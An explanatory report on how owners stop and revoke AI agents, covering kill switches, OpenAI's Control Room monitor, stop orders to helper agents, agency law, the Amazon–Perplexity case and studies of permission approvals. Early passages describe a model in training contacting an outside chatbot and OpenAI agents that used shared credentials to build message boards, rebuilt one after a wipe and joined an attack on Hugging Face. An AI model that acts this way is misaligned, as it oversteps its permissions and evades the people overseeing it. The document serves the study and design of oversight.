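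OpenAI now uses a second model to monitor the training of each of its most advanced models. This monitor can itself trigger the Control Room system to stop the training, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In September, it detected that a model in training had contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor can also mistakenly stop harmless research.

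If Control Room fails or someone attacks it, requests for model output stop until it recovers. In November that rule already covered research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. The company also keeps checking for models that run outside Control Room, because Control Room can't stop them.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research, and OpenAI doesn't describe it as covering customers' agents, so Ana couldn't use it to stop agent B even if her assistant service ran on an OpenAI model. Companies can buy tools to stop their own agents. CrowdStrike, a security company, has introduced one that lets security teams kill rogue agents, according to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*. In September, Nvidia launched Sentry, which is designed to quarantine agents that leave their boundaries, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill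 switch’ is complicated*.

Such tools first have to detect that something is wrong. PYMNTS gives the example of an agent that pays a supplier twice under an employee's login, which looks like ordinary work to security software.

### Helpers that keep running

Suppose agent B has asked agent C to find a restaurant for Friday. Stopping agent B doesn't by itself stop agent C, which may run as a separate program on another company's computers. The stop order has to pass from B to C, and then to any helper C is using. If one program in the chain has crashed or doesn't pass on the order, everything below it keeps running. In reports Khan collected, users complained that cancellation failed to reach the deepest active agent.

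A helper can also keep spreading a mistake it has already picked up. Zhan and colleagues set up a smart home in which a planning agent gave an assistant a faulty schedule, and the assistant sent wrong commands to a lamp. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule.

When the researchers blocked the schedule before the assistant had read it, no wrong commands followed. But when they blocked it 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, the assistant sent another 13 wrong commands per run on average, as many as with no intervention. When the alarm went off, the assistant had yet to create almost all of the harmful commands that could still be prevented, so cancelling the waiting commands would have prevented few of them.

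Blocking every device stopped the wrong commands but also stopped the healthy automation agent. AIRLOCK, the researchers' own system, records which agent has read what. It blocked all the wrong commands and left the automation agent running, but in this late case, stopping the assistant's team did the same. With the early alarm, blocking the schedule at its source preserved all 45 of the assistant's correct answers, while AIRLOCK preserved 9. The record was more useful in the researchers' larger tests, where AIRLOCK saved far more healthy work than other methods that stopped every harmful action. AIRLOCK also relies on agents not actively trying to evade it.

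A kill switch stops the agents that are running, but new agents can take over from them. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had used shared credentials to turn a software repository into a message board. According to Zhan and colleagues, OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. That stopped the running agents but didn't close the opening they had used, and within two days newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents used it, and some 700 joined the attack.

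The assistant service can prepare for this by keeping a list of every helper agent as it starts. When Ana presses "Stop", the service should first prevent any agent in the task from starting new helpers, and then stop each agent on the list. Otherwise agent C could start agent D while the service was still stopping agent B.

Time limits help if the order to stop gets lost. EdgeCitadel, the software underneath AIRLOCK, gives tasks a *lease* and ends them when the lease runs out. Agent C might get a five-minute lease that the assistant service has to keep renewing. If Ana stops the task, the service stops renewing the lease, and agent C ends within five minutes even if no message reaches it. The computer that runs agent C has to enforce the lease, because agent C could ignore it. In IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular similarly recommends credentials that expire so that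 agents "don't operate in perpetuity".

Neither method gives Ana control over another company's computers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can act on all of them by itself. When several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, no single one can do this, and on the open internet there may be no common authority. The assistant service should therefore agree with its partners in advance who will stop a helper, how fast and with what confirmation. If a helper comes from an unknown company, the service can do little more than refuse the helper's requests.

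### Who may press the switch

The earlier rule that many people may stop an agent but few may restart it applies here too. IT Brew points out that the software vendor and the customer's head of IT may both claim control of the kill switch. They need to agree on who controls it before an emergency, because the vendor may see a fault that affects all its customers, while the customer knows which work must not stop.

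Few organisations automatically block an agent that strays. In a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, only 11% reported doing so, according to PYMNTS. Another 38% hold the action until somebody approves it, and 24% only record it. Holding a payment for approval can be sensible if the payment really waits, and Khan's tests suggest that organisations relying on approval should check that it does.

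Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. "High-risk" refers to uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, so an assistant that books Ana's meetings probably isn't covered. The article doesn't specify where in the system the stop has to act.

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill from September proposes an "emergency button". As IT Brew describes it, the House bill puts this duty on developers, so it wouldn't necessarily give Ana a button of her own. A developer could comply by stopping the model, but agent B's program might still send the messages it had ready.

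Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is close to impossible today and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's out. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, another security company, suggests listing all agents and dividing them into small groups, each with controls the cloud provider already offers. A firm can then stop the agents handling invoices without stopping those answering customers.

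### The harm of stopping halfway

If Ana stops agent B after its first step, it will have cancelled Thursday's meeting without creating Friday's or telling the guests. Letting it finish might have been better. But if agent B is deleting her mail, stopping it immediately is better because she keeps the messages it hasn't yet deleted.

Developers can reduce the damage by changing the order of the steps. Agent B could book Friday's meeting first, then write to the guests, and cancel Thursday's meeting last. A stop would then leave an extra meeting, which is easier to correct than a missing one. Where no order is safe, the service could run the steps as a fixed program once Ana has approved them. When told to stop, the program could complete or reverse the current group of steps without further decisions by the model.

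Ana might therefore have two buttons, "Stop now" and "Finish this step, then stop". The second should have a short time limit, after which it acts like the first, because a hijacked agent could otherwise keep running by claiming that its step is unfinished. If the service itself detects something suspicious, it should use "Stop now".

A stop can have much more serious consequences for companies. IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that depend on it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused output from its most advanced models for research runs that could, for example, execute code. It says that meeting its new security standards for research brought "great cost and delays". People deciding whether to press the switch will feel such consequences immediately but won't see the harm they prevent, which is a reason to agree beforehand on what should trigger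 a stop.

When an agent built on a framework like LangGraph restarts, resuming an interrupted step may repeat actions that the step had already completed, so the guests could get the same message twice. Before agent B continues, the service should compare its log with the mailbox and the calendar and show Ana which actions took effect. If it can't tell whether a message went out, it should leave that message to her.

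## Who has the legal right to authorise an agent and to end its authority?

Tokens and permission records determine what agent B can do, but the law determines whether Ana has to pay for a hotel room that it books after she revokes its access. That question belongs mainly to agency law, the body of rules about people who act for others. A lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity centres on another legal question, whether a user like Ana is entitled to let an agent into a shop's website in the first place.

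### A principal can always revoke

In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the *principal*, and under her control. The agent is a person or an organisation, such as a broker who sells a house for its owner. The term *legal agent* distinguishes this kind of agent from an AI agent.

American agency law comes mostly from state courts and legislatures. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarises it. The Restatement isn't itself law, but judges often follow it.

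A legal agent has *actual authority* when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants it to act. Under the Restatement, she can revoke that authority whatever they have agreed. Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, likewise explains that revocation takes effect even if it breaks a contract. Suppose Ana hires Leo, a human assistant, for the year and dismisses him in March. He may be able to sue her for lost pay, but he can't keep booking trips in her name.

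Ana's revocation takes effect between her and Leo only when he has notice of it. His authority can also end even if Ana says nothing, if he should conclude from events that she would no longer want him to act. For example, if Leo knows that the organisers have cancelled her conference, he shouldn't book the hotel.

Under agency law, a legal agent may appoint a helper, called a *subagent*, only if it has authority to do so. The agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Leo's permission to make bookings for Ana doesn't by itself let him pass the job to a friend.

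Some powers are harder to revoke. Suppose Ana borrows money and gives the lender the power to sell her shares if she doesn't repay. This is a *power given as security*, which exists to protect the lender. Unless they agreed otherwise, Ana can't revoke it, and it ends when she repays the loan.

Ana's AI agents work for her benefit, so this exception shouldn't normally apply to them. An assistant service couldn't make its access irrevocable just by saying so in its terms. A lender whose software collects repayments from her bank account might have a better claim. The bank would still refuse the software's requests once Ana had revoked its token, because a token doesn't show whether the power behind it was given as security, and the lender would have to take the matter to court.

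### When others can still rely on the agent

Leo may still be able to commit Ana to a deal after he loses his actual authority. He has *apparent authority* if a hotel reasonably believes that he acts for her and that belief is traceable to something she said or did. Under the Restatement, apparent authority lasts until the belief stops being reasonable, which may be well after she dismisses him.

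California's statute gives outsiders even stronger protection in one respect. Under the California Civil Code's *Termination Of Agency* (2010), a deal made in good faith binds the principal if the other side had no actual knowledge of the revocation. A hotel that should have known about Leo's dismissal, but didn't, might therefore be better off in California than under the Restatement. The same protection applies if the principal has died, in which case the deal binds her heirs. (The legislature may have amended the text since 2010.)

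### Software is not a legal agent

According to Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, a computer program can't be a legal agent, even if it acts as a go-between. Agency requires both sides to consent, and it imposes duties on the agent. A program can't accept legal duties, and nobody can sue it for breaking them. A model law on software contracts uses the term "electronic agent", which Kleinberger calls oxymoronic.

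The rules about people are still a useful guide. Kleinberger recommends asking whether X is an agent of Y for the purpose of a particular consequence, rather than in the abstract. In Ana's case, the consequence is whether the hotel can hold her to a booking that agent B made. A court could hold her to it by treating agent B as her tool and its messages as her own.

It could also look at the assistant service, which is a company and can be a legal agent. The service's terms may deny that it acts as Ana's agent, but that doesn't decide the matter. According to Kleinberger, the test is whether the actual relationship has the elements of agency, including that the service acts on her behalf and under her control.

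### Revoked at 10:05, booked at 10:20

Suppose that on Monday Ana writes to a hotel that her assistant will arrange her room. At 10:05 on Tuesday, she revokes agent B's permissions on the assistant service's website. A copy of its access token still works, and at 10:20 agent B accepts the hotel's offer of a non-refundable room for $300. If a court treated the assistant service as Ana's legal agent, the likely results under the Restatement would be:

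| What happened | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|
| The hotel has heard nothing more from Ana | Ana, who may be able to recover it from the service |
| Ana told the hotel at 10:10 that agent B no longer acts for her | The hotel or the service, but not Ana |
| Ana never wrote to the hotel, and agent B wrote from the service's own address | The hotel or the service, because Ana did nothing to suggest that agent B acted for her |
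| Agent B accepted the offer at 10:03, and the hotel's confirmation arrived at 10:20 | Ana, because agent B had authority when it accepted |

The first row is the most worrying for owners because Ana may still owe the hotel $300 even though she did everything the service asked of her. If agent B writes from Ana's mailbox, the hotel may not know that software is involved, which makes its belief easier to defend.

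Ana's claim against the service depends on when the service had notice of the revocation. If she clicks "Revoke" on the service's website, it has notice at 10:05. If she revokes access on her mail provider's website, the service may find out only when a request fails, and even then it may be unable to tell revocation from expiry. It could then argue that it still had actual authority at 10:20. Ana should therefore tell the service as well as the mail provider.

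The service can help notify outsiders that agent B no longer acts for Ana. Its log records whom agent B has been dealing with, so at 10:06 the service could write to everyone with unfinished business. It should send these messages from an address agent B can't use, and only to people who need them, because a notice to Ana's whole address book would reveal more about her affairs than it protected.

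Software could also give notice automatically. If the hotel checked agent B's status before accepting a booking and saw "revoked", it could hardly claim to have believed that the agent still had authority. If the status was still "valid" at 10:20, that would support the hotel's case, so a technical delay in revocation can cost the owner money. As such checks become common, courts may find it less reasonable for a business to skip them. California's requirement of actual knowledge might protect a hotel that forgot to check, but a hotel that deliberately avoided checking would struggle to show good faith.

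### May Ana admit an agent that a website forbids?

This conflict rarely arises with Ana's mailbox, because her mail provider has registered the assistant service as a client and offers her a consent screen, so both she and the provider have agreed to the access. When an agent works in her browser, the website's operator may never have agreed to its access.

American courts faced a similar conflict before AI agents existed. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' permission, it also had promotional messages sent to their friends through Facebook. Facebook told it to stop, but it carried on.

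In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power Ventures violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, by accessing users' accounts after Facebook had revoked its permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the case as allowing a platform to revoke an outside company's access even if users have voluntarily shared their passwords. On this view, an outside company needs permission from both the user and the platform, and either can withdraw it.

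Amazon tried to apply the same reasoning to Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. Comet's AI assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account, look for products and place orders. In an October letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet was evading its attempts to identify the assistant, and that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon sued in November.

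In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop its AI assistant from shopping on Amazon while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, quotes the lower court's finding that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The appeals court concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all, and it didn't decide which permission counts.

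That conclusion depends on how the assistant worked:

1. The user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The user's browser, running on the user's own computer, sends the requests to Amazon.

The court held that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, because only the browser communicates with Amazon. Smith, like Kleinberger, treats the software as a tool. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the assistant does not count as a person under that law.

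Amazon relied on *Power Ventures*, but Smith pointed out that the court in that case assumed access without discussing it. He worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. Because the law is mainly a criminal statute, courts resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour.

Smith limits the ruling to the meaning of "access" under the anti-hacking laws and to the facts before the court, so it does not establish a right to use AI agents. Smith also leaves open what would happen if Perplexity controlled the assistant differently. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with customers.

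Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later. Amazon now claims that the role of Perplexity's own servers contradicts what Perplexity told the appeals court. If Amazon can show that those servers played a more direct part, it could weaken the factual basis of the August ruling.

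At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had narrowed the amended lawsuit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims.

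So in the western United States, Ana's consent may protect an agent's developer from a hacking claim if the agent works through her own browser. But it doesn't oblige a website to let the agent in. In September Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. A website may enforce such terms against its own customer, for example by suspending Ana's account.

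### What the platforms are worried about

*Delegation Rights*, the preprint on agents that work inside people's accounts, lists several security reasons platforms have for wanting a veto. Automated use can increase the load on a website's servers, confuse fraud-detection systems, and expose other people's data. An agent company may not pay for all the harm it causes, because some of it falls on the platform or on users who never chose an agent.

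The appeals court found that Amazon's evidence of security risks was limited. Perplexity argued that Amazon's expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks and that Perplexity had since addressed them. Only one example in the expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. The court's finding is limited to the evidence in this case and doesn't show that shopping agents are safe.

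Amazon also argues that agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. But platforms have commercial reasons to keep agents out too. Perplexity responded to the lawsuit by accusing Amazon of trying to block Comet because AI agents don't see its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, according to Constantin, and it launched its own agents in 2025.

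This creates a problem for tokens that name both the user and the agent, because a website could use the agent's name to block every agent made by a competitor. Part of the Amazon dispute is about this. Perplexity chose not to send Amazon a label showing that an AI agent was active, which Amazon could have used to block the agent. If agents that identify themselves are reliably blocked, developers have a reason to disguise them.

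### A right to use certified agents

*Delegation Rights* proposes a way out. A user could authorize software to do what she may already do in her own account, and a platform couldn't refuse the software merely because it was automated. In return, the agent would need a certificate showing that it met certain conditions:

- The user has explicitly authorized it, and she can revoke that authorization.
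- It acts as her representative, under her identity, and stays within her existing rights on the platform.
- It keeps records that others can audit.
- It respects limits on how often it may send requests, and collects no more data than it needs.
- It meets security standards.

A platform could still exclude an agent that had no certificate or broke the conditions. An agent that kept shopping after Ana revoked its authority would lose its protection. The right also wouldn't let an agent bypass logins, payment security or the tests that websites use to tell people from software.

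The economic argument concerns what the preprint calls *hold-up*. Suppose an assistant service spends $40,000 adapting its agent to one shop's website and expects $60,000 in return. The shop then threatens to block the agent unless the service pays it $30,000. The service pays, since keeping the other $30,000 is better than getting nothing, but it has lost $10,000. If the service expects this, it won't adapt the agent, even though the work would have been worth more than it cost.

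An unconditional right for users would remove the shop's threat, but the agent service would have too little reason to prevent fraud and overloaded servers if the shop bears the cost. Shops must also invest in logins, fraud detection and reliable systems, and they can argue that they will invest less if they must admit agents that raise their costs. Certification is meant to protect useful agents while letting platforms refuse dangerous ones.

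According to the preprint, users have a stronger case where most of the value comes from their own instructions and the agent's skill, while platforms have a stronger case where other people's privacy is at stake. By that test, an agent that reorders Ana's printer ink deserves more protection than one that messages her friends, as Power Ventures did.

This argument rests on an economic model, whose simulations illustrate it but don't estimate the costs and benefits of any real dispute. A certificate that was expensive to obtain could also favour large agent companies. And the shop, like the hotel, would still need a prompt, reliable way to learn that Ana had revoked her authorization.

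### Laws that make withdrawal easier

Article 7(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. If Ana could connect her mailbox with two clicks but had to telephone the assistant service to disconnect it, the service would probably be breaking this rule. Her withdrawal wouldn't make the service's earlier use of her data unlawful.

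Article 7(3) applies only if the service relies on Ana's consent as its legal basis. The GDPR allows other bases, including that the processing is necessary to perform a contract, and the service could argue that Ana hired it to read her mail. Her click on "Allow" doesn't settle which basis the service relies on, because OAuth consent is different from GDPR consent.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive addresses the conflict between owner and platform in banking. It lets customers allow another company to read their online payment accounts or start payments from them, and it generally requires the bank to cooperate. The company must be authorized or registered with a regulator. The bank may refuse access only for justified, documented reasons related to unauthorized or fraudulent access. This is a working precedent for a system resembling certified delegation, though it covers a much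 narrower set of services than shopping or email.

The directive also lets Ana withdraw consent to a series of payments, and any later payment in the series then counts as unauthorized. But once she has consented to a company starting a particular payment, she generally can't revoke that payment. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on a replacement law in November 2025. It would require banks to give customers a dashboard where they can see and withdraw the access they have granted, but it still needed formal adoption and a transition period.

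American rules are less settled. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would limit a company's access to a customer's bank data to one year unless the customer renewed it. The company would have to make revoking access as easy as granting it, and tell the bank when a customer revoked access. The Bureau began reconsidering the rule in August 2025, and in October a federal court in Kentucky barred the Bureau from enforcing it until the reconsideration was finished.

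The Bureau reopened several questions, including who may request a customer's data on her behalf. The underlying statute gives the right to consumers, including an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one. The Bureau asked whether a representative must owe the customer a legal duty of loyalty. If so, an assistant service might have to accept the duties of a legal agent before it could use Ana's right to her bank data.

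## Do account owners use their controls, and what happens when they do not?

Ana can look up every permission on file and end any of them in a minute, but nothing normally prompts her to look. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that most of the five commercial agents it examined give users prominent controls over permissions they granted earlier, but few of the 21 research designs it reviewed do. Researchers were already studying whether people use such controls before AI agents became common.

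### Access that people forget

Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) surveyed 432 Google users for *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, then invited most of them back. In the second round, 214 people installed a browser extension that read the list of outside apps connected to their accounts, so the researchers could ask about those specific apps.

Of the 214 people, 143 had given outside apps access to their account data, with an average of six apps each. The apps had held access for an average of 285 days, and the oldest for almost seven years.

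The researchers showed each of the 143 participants up to three of their own apps. A third couldn't remember authorising at least one of them, and about half hadn't known that at least one could access their account data. Some had deleted an app from their phone and assumed that this ended its access. A few had trusted an app because Google allowed it to request access.

Four in five respondents said they rarely or never reviewed the list of apps with access to their Google account. Once they saw it, 43% wanted to remove at least one app. The odds of wanting to keep an app were about six times higher if the respondent had used it in the past month, but Google's page didn't show when an app was last used. Many respondents were therefore willing to revoke access, but they had no occasion to do it and lacked the most useful information for deciding.

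Not all account owners know how to use their controls. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), a study of phone apps, 57.9% of the ordinary users said they had no idea how to remove a permission. Some worried that removing one would break a working app.

### What people do with approval requests

Just over half of the respondents to Balash's second survey said they would want an app to ask for approval every time it used their account. Coding agents have worked roughly this way, so their users' behavior can show how people respond to repeated requests.

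Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. In the mode that was its default until August 2026, it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% were harmful, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

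An experiment in the same article provides stronger evidence. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

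The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who got past 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start. And Anthropic published these results to justify an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the testers would have to be several times more careful with their own files for their review to be a reliable safeguard.

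Many users stop permission requests altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to do this. A user can confine the agent to a sandbox, which is safe but needs new settings for each new ability, or turn off all requests, which is usually unsafe. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked programmers and other software workers about their habits. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

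| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They would never give an agent access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |

People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the first figure is probably too high and the fourth too low. One interviewee complained that constant requests defeat the purpose of an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The last row shows that many professionals say they would refuse something Ana has already granted.

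Careful reading doesn't help if the request says too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. (These are all reports of trouble, so they don't show how often approval fails.)

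### Can fewer or better requests help?

An agent can ask less often by *batching*, which means putting several steps into one request. Agent B could ask Ana once to approve its plan to cancel Thursday's meeting, book Friday's and write to six guests, instead of asking her three times.

Users seem to engage more with plans. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. But a user may reject a plan because she wants a different approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that users would notice a dangerous step. A plan also can't cover what the agent discovers later. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end.

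Two other approaches are to ask the owner only about risky actions and to let the owner set rules in advance. In the preprint *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested both on 113 Americans who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions in a day of email and travel. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

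One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model decides what to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
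| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Setting rules gave the weakest protection. Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then said yes more often than the other groups. They had individually approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. They still felt about as much in control as everyone else.

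Yan doesn't establish why they approved more. Part of the reason may be that cautious people chose "never" and so didn't see the later requests, leaving the more willing ones to answer. This can't explain the whole difference, because 19 of the 35 people who set rules approved the lounge pass when asked. That is 54% of the whole group, even counting everyone who didn't get the request as a refusal, compared with 32% of those who approved every action. People may also have felt that they had already been careful by writing a rule.

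Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since an owner is entitled to widen a task. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Of the 23 rule-setters who were asked to let the assistant read their private messages, 17 agreed, and it's harder to believe that so many of them wanted this.

The model in Yan's second group identified all seven unrequested actions and referred them to users, who approved 46% of them. Asking only about risky actions therefore saved time without blocking more actions. Anthropic's automated reviewer instead blocks risky commands itself, and the agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. In the experiment with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the reviewer had allowed.

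That is a large advantage, but Anthropic measured it on commands typed into a computer rather than on actions in a mailbox. The reviewer also lets actions through without asking the user, so it takes over part of the owner's power to approve. If it could only refuse, it would fit the rule that many parties may reduce access. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

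Software could also predict what the owner would decide. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant, mainly by answering 20 questions about sharing their data. The researchers used those answers to build a model that predicted people's decisions with 85.1% accuracy.

Participants often shared data that a task didn't need. When they wrongly believed an item was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model that learns to predict such choices accurately can still make bad decisions, because it learns to overshare too. For a similar reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since people may have approved only because they were tired.

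### What surveys of firms can show

Firms do not seem to do better, even though they have administrators to manage access. In one Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 11% of respondents reported automatically blocking a straying agent. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year, yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, so at least half of the respondents must belong to both groups. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents.

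Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Five days before its release, the Cloud Security Alliance announced another survey for a different vendor, Zenity. In the Token Security survey, 65% of respondents reported an incident involving an AI agent in the past year. In the Zenity survey, the figure was 47%, according to the alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). The surveys may have reached different people or defined an incident differently. Either way, the 18-point gap is a good reason not to treat either figure as the true rate.

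*Automating OAuth Grant Management* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a smaller survey of 45 security leaders, in which 45% were neglecting to manage apps connected through OAuth and another 33% relied on manual work. The first figure represents about 20 people. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share could be between about 30% and 60%. The Hacker News (2026) later described the same 45% as "doing nothing to monitor OAuth grants at scale", which is a different claim, because a firm can monitor its grants and still neglect to clean them up.

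Surveys like these can show that people in the job recognise a problem, and sometimes that their confidence doesn't match their experience, but the surveys aren't a reliable measure of how common the problem is, especially when the sponsor sells the remedy.

Hutchinson's company, Material Security, has better evidence in its own product's records. *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026) counts 22,332 apps connected to the Google accounts of 21 customers. Nobody had used 47.2% of them in the past 90 days, but all of these still had their access. It also counts 1,064 apps that still held a valid credential although every user had left, changed roles or stopped using the app, and 463 of those had permissions that Google classes as sensitive or restricted.

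One of the connected apps was Clockwise, a calendar assistant that no longer exists as an independent product. It still had permission to read and change calendars and email at several customers. Another was named "gamma.com.ai" and resembled Gamma, a popular tool for making presentations, but employees who clicked "Allow" had given an unrelated developer access to their accounts.

The 21 customers aren't a random sample either, and they had all bought a security product. But the records don't depend on anyone's memory or on how a question was worded. They also match what Balash found on personal accounts five years earlier.

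### When somebody else uses the access

Forgotten access becomes harmful when somebody misuses it. In 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's website chat tool. Firms had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The attackers reportedly used the tokens to get into the Salesforce data of more than 700 organisations.

Each of those organisations had approved a connection at some point, and the attackers used the access it allowed, so no new mistake was needed. Organisations that had stopped using Drift but left the connection in place were exposed for no benefit. Those that used Drift every day had a good reason to keep the connection, and a review of old permissions would probably not have removed it. Narrower scopes would have helped these customers more, because they limit what a thief can read.

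In the EvilTokens campaign of 2026, attackers' grants reportedly survived password changes, which is possible because OAuth gives software its own credentials. An owner who notices something odd and changes her password may believe she has shut the intruder out, but she needs to revoke the grant to do that. Earlier studies give little reason to expect her to find the page where she can revoke it. A provider could help by listing connected apps whenever someone changes a password and offering to revoke access for all of them.

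In both thefts, people stole or obtained access and used it themselves, so these cases don't show how often agents misbehave. They are relevant because AI agents usually connect to accounts through the same kind of tokens, and each new agent adds another connection that someone can forget or steal.

Long-lived tokens made another theft worse. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that attackers broke into the Internet Archive in 2024 with tokens for GitLab, a service that stores source code. The tokens had been valid for 22 months, and the attackers took seven terabytes of data. A one-year limit on the tokens would have ended that access ten months sooner, though it might not have prevented the theft.

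### Should permissions expire by default?

If owners rarely revoke access, it could expire automatically unless they renew it. In a survey by Balash and colleagues, 95% of the 214 participants wanted a reminder to review their apps at least once a year, and 91% would accept having to reapprove them that often. However, participants had just seen a list of apps they had forgotten, and agreeing in a survey takes little effort.

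Most people ignore their lists of connected apps, so expiry protects them where a reminder wouldn't. An agent keeps its access if the owner ignores a reminder, but loses it if the owner ignores a renewal request.

The cost depends on the rule. Ana has two connections and four permissions:

| Rule | Requests to Ana in a year | Longest that forgotten access lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 0 | No limit |
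| Each connection expires after a year | 2 | 1 year |
| Each connection expires after 30 days | About 24 | 30 days |
| Each permission expires after 30 days | About 49 | 30 days |
| A connection expires after 90 days without use | 0 while she keeps using it | 90 days |

Ana's 30-day refresh tokens already put her in the third row, unless her provider issues a new refresh token at each renewal. In that case, the access could continue indefinitely.

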